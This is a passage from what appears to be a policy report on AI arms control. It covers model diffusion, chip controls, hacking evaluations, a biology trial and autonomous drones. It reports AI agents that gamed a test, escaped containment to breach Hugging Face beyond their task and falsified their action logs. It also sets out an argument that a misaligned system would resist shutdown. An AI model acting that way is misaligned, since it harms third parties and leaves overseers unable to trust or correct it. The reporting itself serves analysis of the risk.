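The last row is hard to believe, and it shows how quickly an error in the yearly rate grows when compounded. Even at the 3-fold rate, which is cautious compared with the central estimate, many companies and some universities would become able to carry out the run. Centrifuges took decades to cut the electricity used in uranium enrichment fiftyfold. At 6-fold a year, the compute needed for a given model would fall by the same factor in just over two years.

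Individual models show the same trend. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, with about a fifth of the compute OpenAI had used for GPT-4, yet V3.2 scores 20 points higher on the Capabilities Index. V3.2 also scores within a point of Grok 4, which came out five months earlier and used over 100 times as much compute. The comparison with Grok 4 exaggerates the trend, because that model's compute figure is speculative and Epoch AI thinks the model was probably inefficient for its size.

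The costs in the table cover only the final run. A follower also needs experiments, though probably fewer than the pioneer, since it knows the goal is achievable and often roughly how to achieve it. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, several rivals produced their own within months, some with several times less compute. But the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not let them skip most of the research.

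Cheaper training does not let a poorer developer catch up, because the leaders use the same improvements. If both sides become six times as efficient, a tenfold gap in compute is still tenfold. Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't match them by being clever. The gap matters less for arms control if the danger comes from a fixed capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, because the cost of reaching that capability would keep falling whoever was in the lead.

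### Downloading one

Anyone with an internet connection can download an open-weight model, and many are licensed free of charge. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

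In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measures the lag in hacking ability alone. It compares Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, with earlier private models. GLM-5.2 did about as well as a model four months older on short tasks, and as one nearly seven months older on long simulated attacks. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. It warned that the new result does not predict whether open-weight developers will match the large jump that two private models made in April 2026.

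Other tests suggest a somewhat longer lag. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months in hacking as of October 2026. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that the gap may be almost twice as large as the public ones suggest. If so, Edwards and Emberson's four months could be nearer eight, which is still a short time to negotiate an agreement.

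Running the largest downloaded models takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), according to Tunguz. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 35 H100s. Most individuals can't afford that many, but a company can, and customers can also rent access by the hour or pay for the text a model processes. AISI estimated that one of its long simulated attacks, with a limit of 100 million tokens (fragments of text), cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with the comparable private models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that smaller models, able to run on a consumer graphics card, matched frontier performance within a year or less.

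A developer can't take back a model that people have downloaded. The owner of a private model can watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model. Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and run it where nobody else can see.

Free downloads depend on somebody else paying for the training. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 the company was reportedly planning to keep its next model private, at least at first. Baidu, the Chinese search company, moved towards open models after DeepSeek's success. A government could therefore affect this route by persuading or forcing a handful of developers not to publish their models, which would be much easier than finding every copy afterwards.

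### Stealing or imitating one

Stealing a private model's weights requires breaking into the developer's network or finding a willing employee, and a careful company can make both difficult. Paul Scharre pointed out in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023) that it would take only one person to leak a model. Earlier that year, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

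Stolen weights, unlike a stolen bomb design, are ready to use. A thief needs only enough chips to run the model, far fewer than its developer needed to train it. But the theft doesn't provide the staff and chips to build a successor, and the stolen model falls behind as others release better ones.

A developer can imitate a rival's model without breaking into the rival's systems, by asking the model many questions and training its own model on the answers. The industry loosely calls this distillation. DeepSeek used answers from its own R1 model to train smaller models that Alibaba had published. The best of these scored 94% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 97% for R1, and 62% on difficult science questions, compared with 72% for R1. The smallest scored only 34% on the science questions.

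Copying a frontier model can be cheap. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to imitate R1. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, buying that much text from a leading model would cost $100,000. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from its Claude model. MiniMax may have obtained as many as 100 billion tokens, which would cost $2.5 million at the same price. Google has complained of similar behaviour, and Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one party prompted Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 times to find out how it works.

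Epoch AI guesses that imitation lets a poorer developer get several times more out of its compute, though probably not ten times more. The evidence is thin, since the measured savings vary greatly between benchmarks. Imitators still need large-scale training by trial and error to build a model that reasons well across many kinds of task, and they may do well on familiar tests but not elsewhere. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives imitation as a possible reason why Kimi K3 lagged in a joint British and American test of hacking ability. The leading developers can also refuse to sell access to their best models.

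The single rating for AI in the Belfer report therefore becomes at least five.

| Route | Cost | Complexity | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train first | High | High | About five American companies, with a few Chinese ones close behind |
| Train an equal about three years later | Moderate and falling | Moderate to high | Many companies and governments, some universities |
| Download open weights | Low | Low | Almost anyone, though the largest models need a costly server |
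| Steal weights | Depends on the developer's security | High for the break-in, low afterwards | Capable intelligence services, skilled criminals or a dishonest employee |
| Imitate a private model | Low to moderate | Moderate | Companies that can already train models |

Building a frontier model has become more expensive since 2017, while copying one has become cheaper.

### Chips in place of uranium

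Obtaining the chips for a frontier model is the nearest equivalent to producing fissile material for a nuclear weapon. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Specialists told CyberScoop in 2023 that governments could control chips much more easily than data or algorithms. By then, the United States had barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and had won support from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Washington has since both tightened and loosened the rules. As with the export rules that supplier countries drew up after India's 1974 nuclear test, the buyers never agreed to these controls.

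Some chips get past export controls. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, probably several thousand. Researchers at CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A single developer with 140,000 H100s could have trained Grok 4 in about two and a half months. But smuggled chips go to many buyers, and a large training run needs its chips wired together in one place or a few. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries over the internet, whereas a state without centrifuges can't enrich uranium remotely.

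Export controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building models within months of the frontier, but those companies have far less compute than their American rivals. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Tang Jie, who heads Z.ai, has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Export controls probably contribute to the compute shortage, but so does lower revenue. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI expects the compute gap to persist for two or three years and is unsure after that, because China may learn to make competitive chips.

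Controls on chips weaken over time, unlike controls on fissile material. A bomb needs about as much highly enriched uranium today as it did decades ago, so the IAEA can keep using the same 25 kg threshold. But the number of chips needed to build a given model falls every year, so any limit on chips or compute would have to be lowered regularly to keep blocking the same models. Each cut would affect more ordinary businesses. Chip controls can delay the spread of a capability, and they work best against whoever is trying to reach it first.

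### AI in place of experts

Programs that write code could lower the remaining barrier, expertise, and already do so for some uses of AI. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's makers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. The result supports Allen and Chan's forecast that AI might automate skilled hacking. But specialists ran the experiment, so it is better evidence that AI saves experts time than that a beginner could have done the same.

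There is less reason to think that AI will soon let newcomers build frontier models. Besides writing code, developers have to choose which experiments to run and keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months. They learn much of this by running expensive experiments, and someone still has to pay for the compute even if an AI assistant suggests the experiment.

AI assistance may even widen the gap. Epoch AI points out that the leading companies can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research. In April 2026 it judged that the gains were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected them to grow within a few years. Such assistance would lower the expertise needed to reproduce an old model, but it would also give the companies with the most chips a further advantage in making a new one.

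### Is cryptography the better precedent?

Some people think AI resembles cryptography more than nuclear weapons. AI and cryptography are both software with military uses, and both are hard to invent but easy to copy. They become more accessible as computing gets cheaper, and they have attracted commercial customers and enthusiasts who publish their work. Academic researchers published strong new encryption methods in the late 1970s, but personal computers took more than a decade to become fast enough for ordinary people to use these methods comfortably. After that, export controls could only delay the spread of encryption, and people who make this comparison expect them to do no better with AI.

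The comparison with encryption software is strong for AI models that already exist. A downloaded model crosses a border as easily as Zimmermann's PGP did, and nobody can recall it. The comparison is weaker for new models. Zimmermann wrote PGP on his own, without a data centre, whereas building Grok 4 took xAI as much electricity as a small city uses in months. A government might find a frontier AI developer by looking for large buildings, but it could not have found people writing encryption software that way.

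Ciphers also stay useful longer than AI models do. A sound cipher with a 128-bit key from the 1990s is still good enough for nearly every purpose, so once such ciphers had spread, the government had little left to withhold. AI models fall behind within months, so a state could let last year's models circulate and still gain something by controlling the newest, especially if defenders used the time before the newest models spread to fix weaknesses those models can find.

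Encryption mostly protects people, so the public had good reason to welcome the government's defeat. But if AI models turn out to help many people cause mass deaths, governments will have a much stronger motive to restrict them, and businesses may object less. A published model would still be just as hard to recall, so restrictions would have to apply before release.

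## How much damage AI can do: tests and incidents

When Allen and Chan rated AI's destructive potential "high" in 2017, they had few incidents to go on. Comparing AI with a nuclear weapon requires asking how much damage AI can do, how easily its owner can demonstrate this, and how sure the owner can be that it will work when used. A single nuclear weapon can destroy a city, one test proves that the design works, and no country has a reliable defence against a large missile attack.

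How much damage AI can do depends on how the damage happens. An AI system may carry out an attack itself with little human help, or it may help people do harm they could not do alone. Some researchers also fear that people could lose control of future systems far more capable than today's. Armed drones are a separate case because their explosives do the damage, whatever software steers them.

### Attacks on simulated networks

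Hacking is the area where researchers have most carefully measured what AI systems can do by themselves. AISI tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take human experts about 20 hours.

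In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. By May a newer version had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range modelled on industrial equipment, which no model had done before.

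A model finishes a long attack only if it rarely fails at any step. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, it would have to succeed at each one about 96% of the time to finish 3 attempts out of 10, and about 98% to finish 6. Small gains in reliability can therefore produce many more completed attacks. With only ten attempts, though, some of the rise from 3 to 6 may be luck.

These networks were easy targets because they had no active defenders or defensive tools, and AISI did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. However, the test may have understated the model's ability, because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and the model was still making progress at that point.

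AISI's later range, Zero Energy, is much harder. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with strong access controls and automated protection against malicious programs. Its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. They spent five months building the range, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

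| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | December | Every completed run |

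The Zero Energy results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took nearly three times as long and cost $429. A state or a criminal group could afford hundreds of such runs.

Zero Energy still had nobody watching for intruders. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and some of Windows' built-in protection, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results did not prove "that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI called the results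 "a floor, not a ceiling".

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results from challenges that use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the "Hard" challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. An attacker who has to disable a particular system on a particular day therefore can't rely on an AI model the way a general can rely on a nuclear warhead.

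### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI systems broke into a real company that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, models that can run commands and use tools by themselves. It had turned off some safeguards and put the agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Some tasks were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

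*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for information about the program that scored their test, rather than for the answers. They believed the program would check how they had obtained each answer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

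OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and took full control of at least one. They obtained passwords and similar credentials, saw a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) says the agents reached five customer datasets. The agents also broke into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

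Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models or datasets that its users download. The known harm was stolen information and several days or weeks of repair work, which included rebuilding machines and replacing credentials.

OpenAI was slow to learn what its agents had done. A monitoring tool had raised an alarm about related activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with the breach the next day. A government might also not know at first that its agents had attacked another country, and might sincerely deny it.

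Wijk and his colleagues had only six days at OpenAI to investigate. They received more than a thousand very long transcripts, which they analysed largely with AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. But Hugging Face had its own records, so the evidence that the attack happened does not depend on OpenAI.

### Attacks by people using AI

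In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its Claude model to spy on companies and governments. It had detected the campaign that September and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The hackers tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work.

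The reported harm was the theft of data from a few organisations, which Anthropic did not name. Some security specialists doubted the account because Anthropic had not published technical evidence they could check. Even on Anthropic's account, a good team of human spies could have done everything the campaign did, though the campaign probably needed fewer people.

Governments reported more disruptive attacks in late 2026. The European Commission detected one on 22 October, and some of its digital tools were still offline four weeks later, according to the Associated Press's *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026). WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports that another attack forced Britain's welfare and pensions department to take services offline. In Canada, intruders got into a system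 that issues export permits, and officials shut it down for a few days. The government has not said whether the intruders took anything.

None of these governments has shown how much AI contributed. Canada said that many of the methods and weaknesses were already well known, and that AI helped attackers find and use them faster. That leaves defenders less time to respond. The tools are also spreading. According to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026), the attackers in the European case reportedly used a free, publicly available program that lets a language model run much of an attack. Microsoft has since found hackers linked to China and North Korea using the same program. Open-weight models, which are months behind the best private ones at hacking, make such programs harder to control.

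### A trial with novices in a laboratory

People using AI could do far more damage with a disease than with a computer virus. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, so a tool that let many more people make a dangerous virus could deserve the same rating as a nuclear weapon. AISI finds that the best language models do far better than people with doctorates on its biology questions, but adds that knowledge alone does not match the help a trained researcher could give in a laboratory.

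Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical skill directly. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory to work out for themselves how to do a series of tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that does not cause disease. A random half of the participants could consult the leading models of mid-2025, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off, while the others had only the ordinary internet.

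Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a substantial effect. The confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. If 6.6% is the right rate without AI, the rate with AI could be between about 2% and 17%. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although the uncertainty range for that estimate also includes no effect.

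The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into virologists. It is weaker evidence about late 2026, because models have improved and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of newer ones. The trial also did not test trained biologists, who need less help with the manual work and might make better use of a model's knowledge.

### Losing control

The most extreme claim about AI's destructive potential is that systems nobody has built yet could kill everyone, which even a large nuclear war might not do. Developers are trying to make AI that does most intellectual work better than people do, including hacking and AI research. They train it largely by rewarding results, so they can't be sure whether a system has learned the goal they intended or another that earned the same rewards. A system with the wrong goal would have a reason to avoid correction or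 shutdown, since either would stop it from reaching that goal. If it could also plan, hack and persuade better than its overseers, it might succeed, and they might never regain control.

The Hugging Face breach supports some parts of this argument. The agents pursued a passing score instead of the task OpenAI had meant to set, and joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside that task. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. One of the investigators called the breach "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

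However, the agents in the breach were pursuing a test score rather than lasting power, and the attack wound down once many of their runs had ended. OpenAI says that the monitoring on its commercial products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. The breach is therefore evidence that training can produce unwanted goals and that a leading developer can fail to contain its own agents. It is much weaker evidence on whether a future system could defeat a determined effort to shut it down. Experts disagree widely about that, and tests of present models cannot settle the question.

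This danger would also give states a different reason to want arms control. A nuclear weapon threatens its owner's enemies and gives its owner influence. An AI system that had escaped control would threaten the country that built it as well, so rivals who believed in the danger would share an interest in preventing it. Rivals who did not believe in it would see arms control only as a request to give up a weapon.

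### Is "high" the right rating?

The record so far puts AI alongside cyber weapons, and below nuclear weapons, in the damage it can do. In the incidents of 2025 and 2026, organisations lost data, working time and access to their own services. None of these incidents caused as much reported damage as NotPetya or as much physical damage as Stuxnet, both of which people made without language models.

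AI may already be able to do more damage than past incidents show. Epoch AI reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its release led to no catastrophe. That is a fair objection to the more dramatic predictions. But most people who can use a new model do not want to attack anyone, and commercial models refuse many dangerous requests. A few months without a disaster show that a capable model does not automatically cause one, but they do not rule out that it could.

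Allen and Chan's rating of "high" is defensible as a judgement about what AI might make possible, mainly because of biology and loss of control, but not as a description of what AI has done. Much of AI's destructive power also depends on what people connect it to. A hydrogen bomb will destroy any city, but a model that can take over a network will do more harm in a country whose hospitals and power stations all depend on poorly defended networks.

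### What a demonstration proves

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949 without announcing it. Within days an American aircraft over the North Pacific collected radioactive dust from the explosion, and in September President Truman told the public. The Americans knew the bomb worked without having to trust a Soviet statement or examine the bomb, though knowing this did not help them protect their cities from it.

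AI evaluations take place on private computers, so outsiders have to trust whoever reports the results. OpenAI's safety rules define a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which includes attacking well-defended systems in new ways when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for Astra, and in September it classified the model as Critical. Developers may have reasons to exaggerate a model's abilities, since an impressive model attracts customers, or to play down a danger that might bring regulation. AISI is more independent, but the Chinese and Russian governments have no particular reason to trust a British agency that tests American models.

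Evaluations also help defenders. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute used leading models to look for weaknesses in its own systems. Defenders and attackers can use a model to find the same flaw, so the damage depends partly on who finds it first.

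Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI may favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. They think attackers often have the easier job because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. AI models' safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse its breach with commercial models, the safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

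Demonstrating an AI model weakens it as a weapon more than a nuclear test weakens a bomb, but probably less than revealing a hacking tool weakens the tool. A tool that exploits one flaw may become useless once the target repairs that flaw, but the model that found the flaw can look for another. To make the model useless, defenders would have to repair flaws faster than models find them, in hospitals and small companies as well as defence ministries.

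Sceptics find a test of a model most convincing when they run it themselves. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports what American and British testers found when they examined a Chinese model themselves. Chinese officials would need access to GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards off to repeat AISI's work, and OpenAI is unlikely to allow that. Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission, but a developer who proves a model's capabilities this way also gives the model to everyone.

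## Autonomous weapons: the same machine with different software

Both armies in Ukraine use small attack drones that do the same damage whether a person or a computer steers them. A typical one has four motors, a camera, a radio and a kilogram or two of explosive, and costs around $500. The pilot usually sits several kilometres away and watches the video through goggles. A small computer on the drone can do some or all of the steering, and with the right program it can also choose what to hit.

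An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody has activated it. Many military drones don't fit this description, and some weapons that do fit it contain no AI, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. Israel's Harpy, for example, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at any radar whose signal matches one in its memory.

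### From steering to choosing

A drone pilot often loses the radio link in the last few hundred metres, because the enemy jams it or hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends. Terminal guidance software flies the drone over this last stretch. The pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works. The drone's computer stores that patch of the image, looks for the closest match in each new frame, and steers towards it.

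If the target is moving, the drone has to aim ahead of it. Many guided weapons use a rule called proportional navigation:

a = N × V × ω

Here a is the sideways acceleration the weapon needs, V is the speed at which it is closing on the target, ω is how fast the direction to the target is turning, and N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If the direction stays the same while the distance shrinks, the two will collide without any correction. If a drone is closing at 30 metres per second and the direction is turning by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) per second, then with N at 3 it must accelerate sideways at 9 metres per second squared, which is nearly the acceleration of gravity.

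With terminal guidance alone, a person still chooses the target, but with target recognition the software can choose it. Developers train a neural network on thousands of labelled pictures, and it learns to draw boxes around objects in new pictures, with a category and a confidence score for each. The developers then set the score above which the drone treats an object as a target.

A recognition program that does well in tests can still pick many wrong targets in the field. Suppose a drone flies over 1,000 vehicles, 10 of which are tanks. If the program recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 2% of other vehicles for tanks, it will pick out nine or ten tanks and about 20 cars, lorries or tractors. About two-thirds of its targets would be wrong. Setting the program to require a closer match would reduce these mistakes, but the drone would miss more tanks.

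| Mode | Who chooses the target | Equipment on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Flown by hand | Pilot | Camera and radio |
| Terminal guidance | Pilot, before the final approach | Camera, radio and small computer |
| Recognition with approval | Software proposes, pilot approves | Camera, radio and small computer |
| Recognition without approval | Software | Camera and small computer; radio optional |

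Only the last mode makes the drone an autonomous weapon, and an engineer might switch to it from the third by changing one setting. A satellite could not detect the change. An inspector who took the drone apart would find the same camera and computer in both modes. To tell which mode the drone used, the inspector would have to read its program, and the owner could load a different one the next day. An inspector could confirm that a drone with no such computer was not autonomous, but a technician could soon add one.

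### The five features

A single small drone can destroy a vehicle or kill a few people, a tiny fraction of the damage a nuclear weapon can do. The number of trained pilots limits how many drones an army can fly by hand at once. Autonomy removes that limit, which is the main reason to expect it could make drones much more destructive.

Guidance computers for drones are cheap. In July 2025 the company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 of them under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 each. At that price, 10,000 drones costing $500 each, plus their computers, would cost about $20 million, far less than one modern fighter aircraft. Fitting the parts takes little skill, but training a recognition program that works in smoke and snow and against an enemy that changes its camouflage is harder.

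The technology behind autonomous weapons is highly dual-use and hard to monitor. Vaynman and Volpe put drones since 2006 in their "dead zone" for these reasons. Outsiders can still observe things like large drone factories and the use of drones in battle, but they learn little from these about whether a person or software chooses the targets.

### What armies have used

Terminal guidance is the best-documented use of AI on drones in Ukraine, with evidence from contracts, recovered electronics and combat footage. How much it helps is less certain. Ukrainian developers have claimed that it raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, but they are selling the equipment, and results depend on the jamming, the weather and the target.

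There is less evidence that software has chosen targets in combat. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said its drones had attacked on a small scale without human oversight, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Its specialists had examined the drone's electronics, which is good evidence of what the drone carried but weaker evidence of how Russian crews used it.

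An earlier case from Libya is equally unclear. United Nations experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had pursued retreating fighters there the year before. The experts described the drones as able to attack without a data link, but didn't establish that one had killed anyone while operating autonomously. The manufacturer said an operator had to approve every attack.

In November 2026 observers still disagreed about whether autonomous weapons were in use, partly because they defined the term differently. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls them "already a reality" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), while experts cited in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* see no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. The ICRC's definition would cover a weapon like the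 Harpy, whereas "fully autonomous" suggests a weapon that makes more of the decisions itself. In Business Standard's *UN-backed talks consider possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons*, activists say drones have struck independently in a few cases, but armies have not deployed such drones widely.

Armies have another way to defeat jamming. Since 2024 both sides in Ukraine have flown drones that trail a thin optical fibre, through which the pilot sends commands and receives video. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag, but it lets a person stay in control until impact. One of Scharre and Lamberth's criteria for whether states will give up a weapon is whether anything else can do its job, and fibre-guided drones can do the job of autonomous ones in some attacks.

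Human control does not guarantee restraint, however. Ukrainian civilians have described being "hunted" by drones on their way to the shops or to school, IBTimes UK reports, and people were flying those drones.

### Civilian parts and commercial models

Small military drones use motors, batteries and cameras from the same factories that supply hobbyists' drones, many of them in China. According to Ukrainian intelligence, the V2U's computer used a type of Nvidia module sold for robots. Much of the software is civilian too. When Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases in June 2025, its drones ran ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that enthusiasts developed for model aircraft. Export controls can make such parts more expensive and slower to obtain, but a government could hardly keep them from an enemy without disrupting a large civilian trade.

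Armed forces also buy frontier models for planning and analysing intelligence. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Early in 2026 it pressed its suppliers to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons.

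On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to replace them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The contract wording it published barred the Pentagon from using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control.

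That wording makes the Pentagon's policy important. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and Trump ordered a revision in June 2026, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. OpenAI has said later changes in policy would not loosen its agreement, but outsiders have little chance of checking this because the models run on classified networks.

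The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. IANS cites a Washington Post report that the American military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages one every minute and a half, but many people can work in parallel, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent checking a target. A chatbot that proposes targets for officers to approve is not an autonomous weapon, but approval means little if the officers lack the time or information to disagree.

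A supplier's rules restrain an army only if the army can't easily switch to another supplier, and the Pentagon had several others. Developers have even less control over how open-weight models are used. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's LLaMA models, although Meta's licence prohibited military use.

### The talks in Geneva and New York

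Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Any of its 128 parties can block a decision. In 2023 the parties asked a Group of Governmental Experts to agree on elements of a possible set of rules, without deciding whether the rules would be binding.

The group's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon stays within the definition even if a person sets the parameters of its targets in advance. The draft prohibits using systems whose effects an army cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it tells states not to make or stockpile systems that they cannot use lawfully. It also lists practical measures:

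- limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks;
- making sure that people can deactivate the system in time;
- preventing the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
- reviewing any modification that significantly affects how it selects and attacks targets.

The prohibitions largely repeat existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians. Russia concluded from this that no new restrictions were necessary, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. But the practical measures would make the law more specific, since it does not currently specify how long a drone may search for targets or over how large an area.

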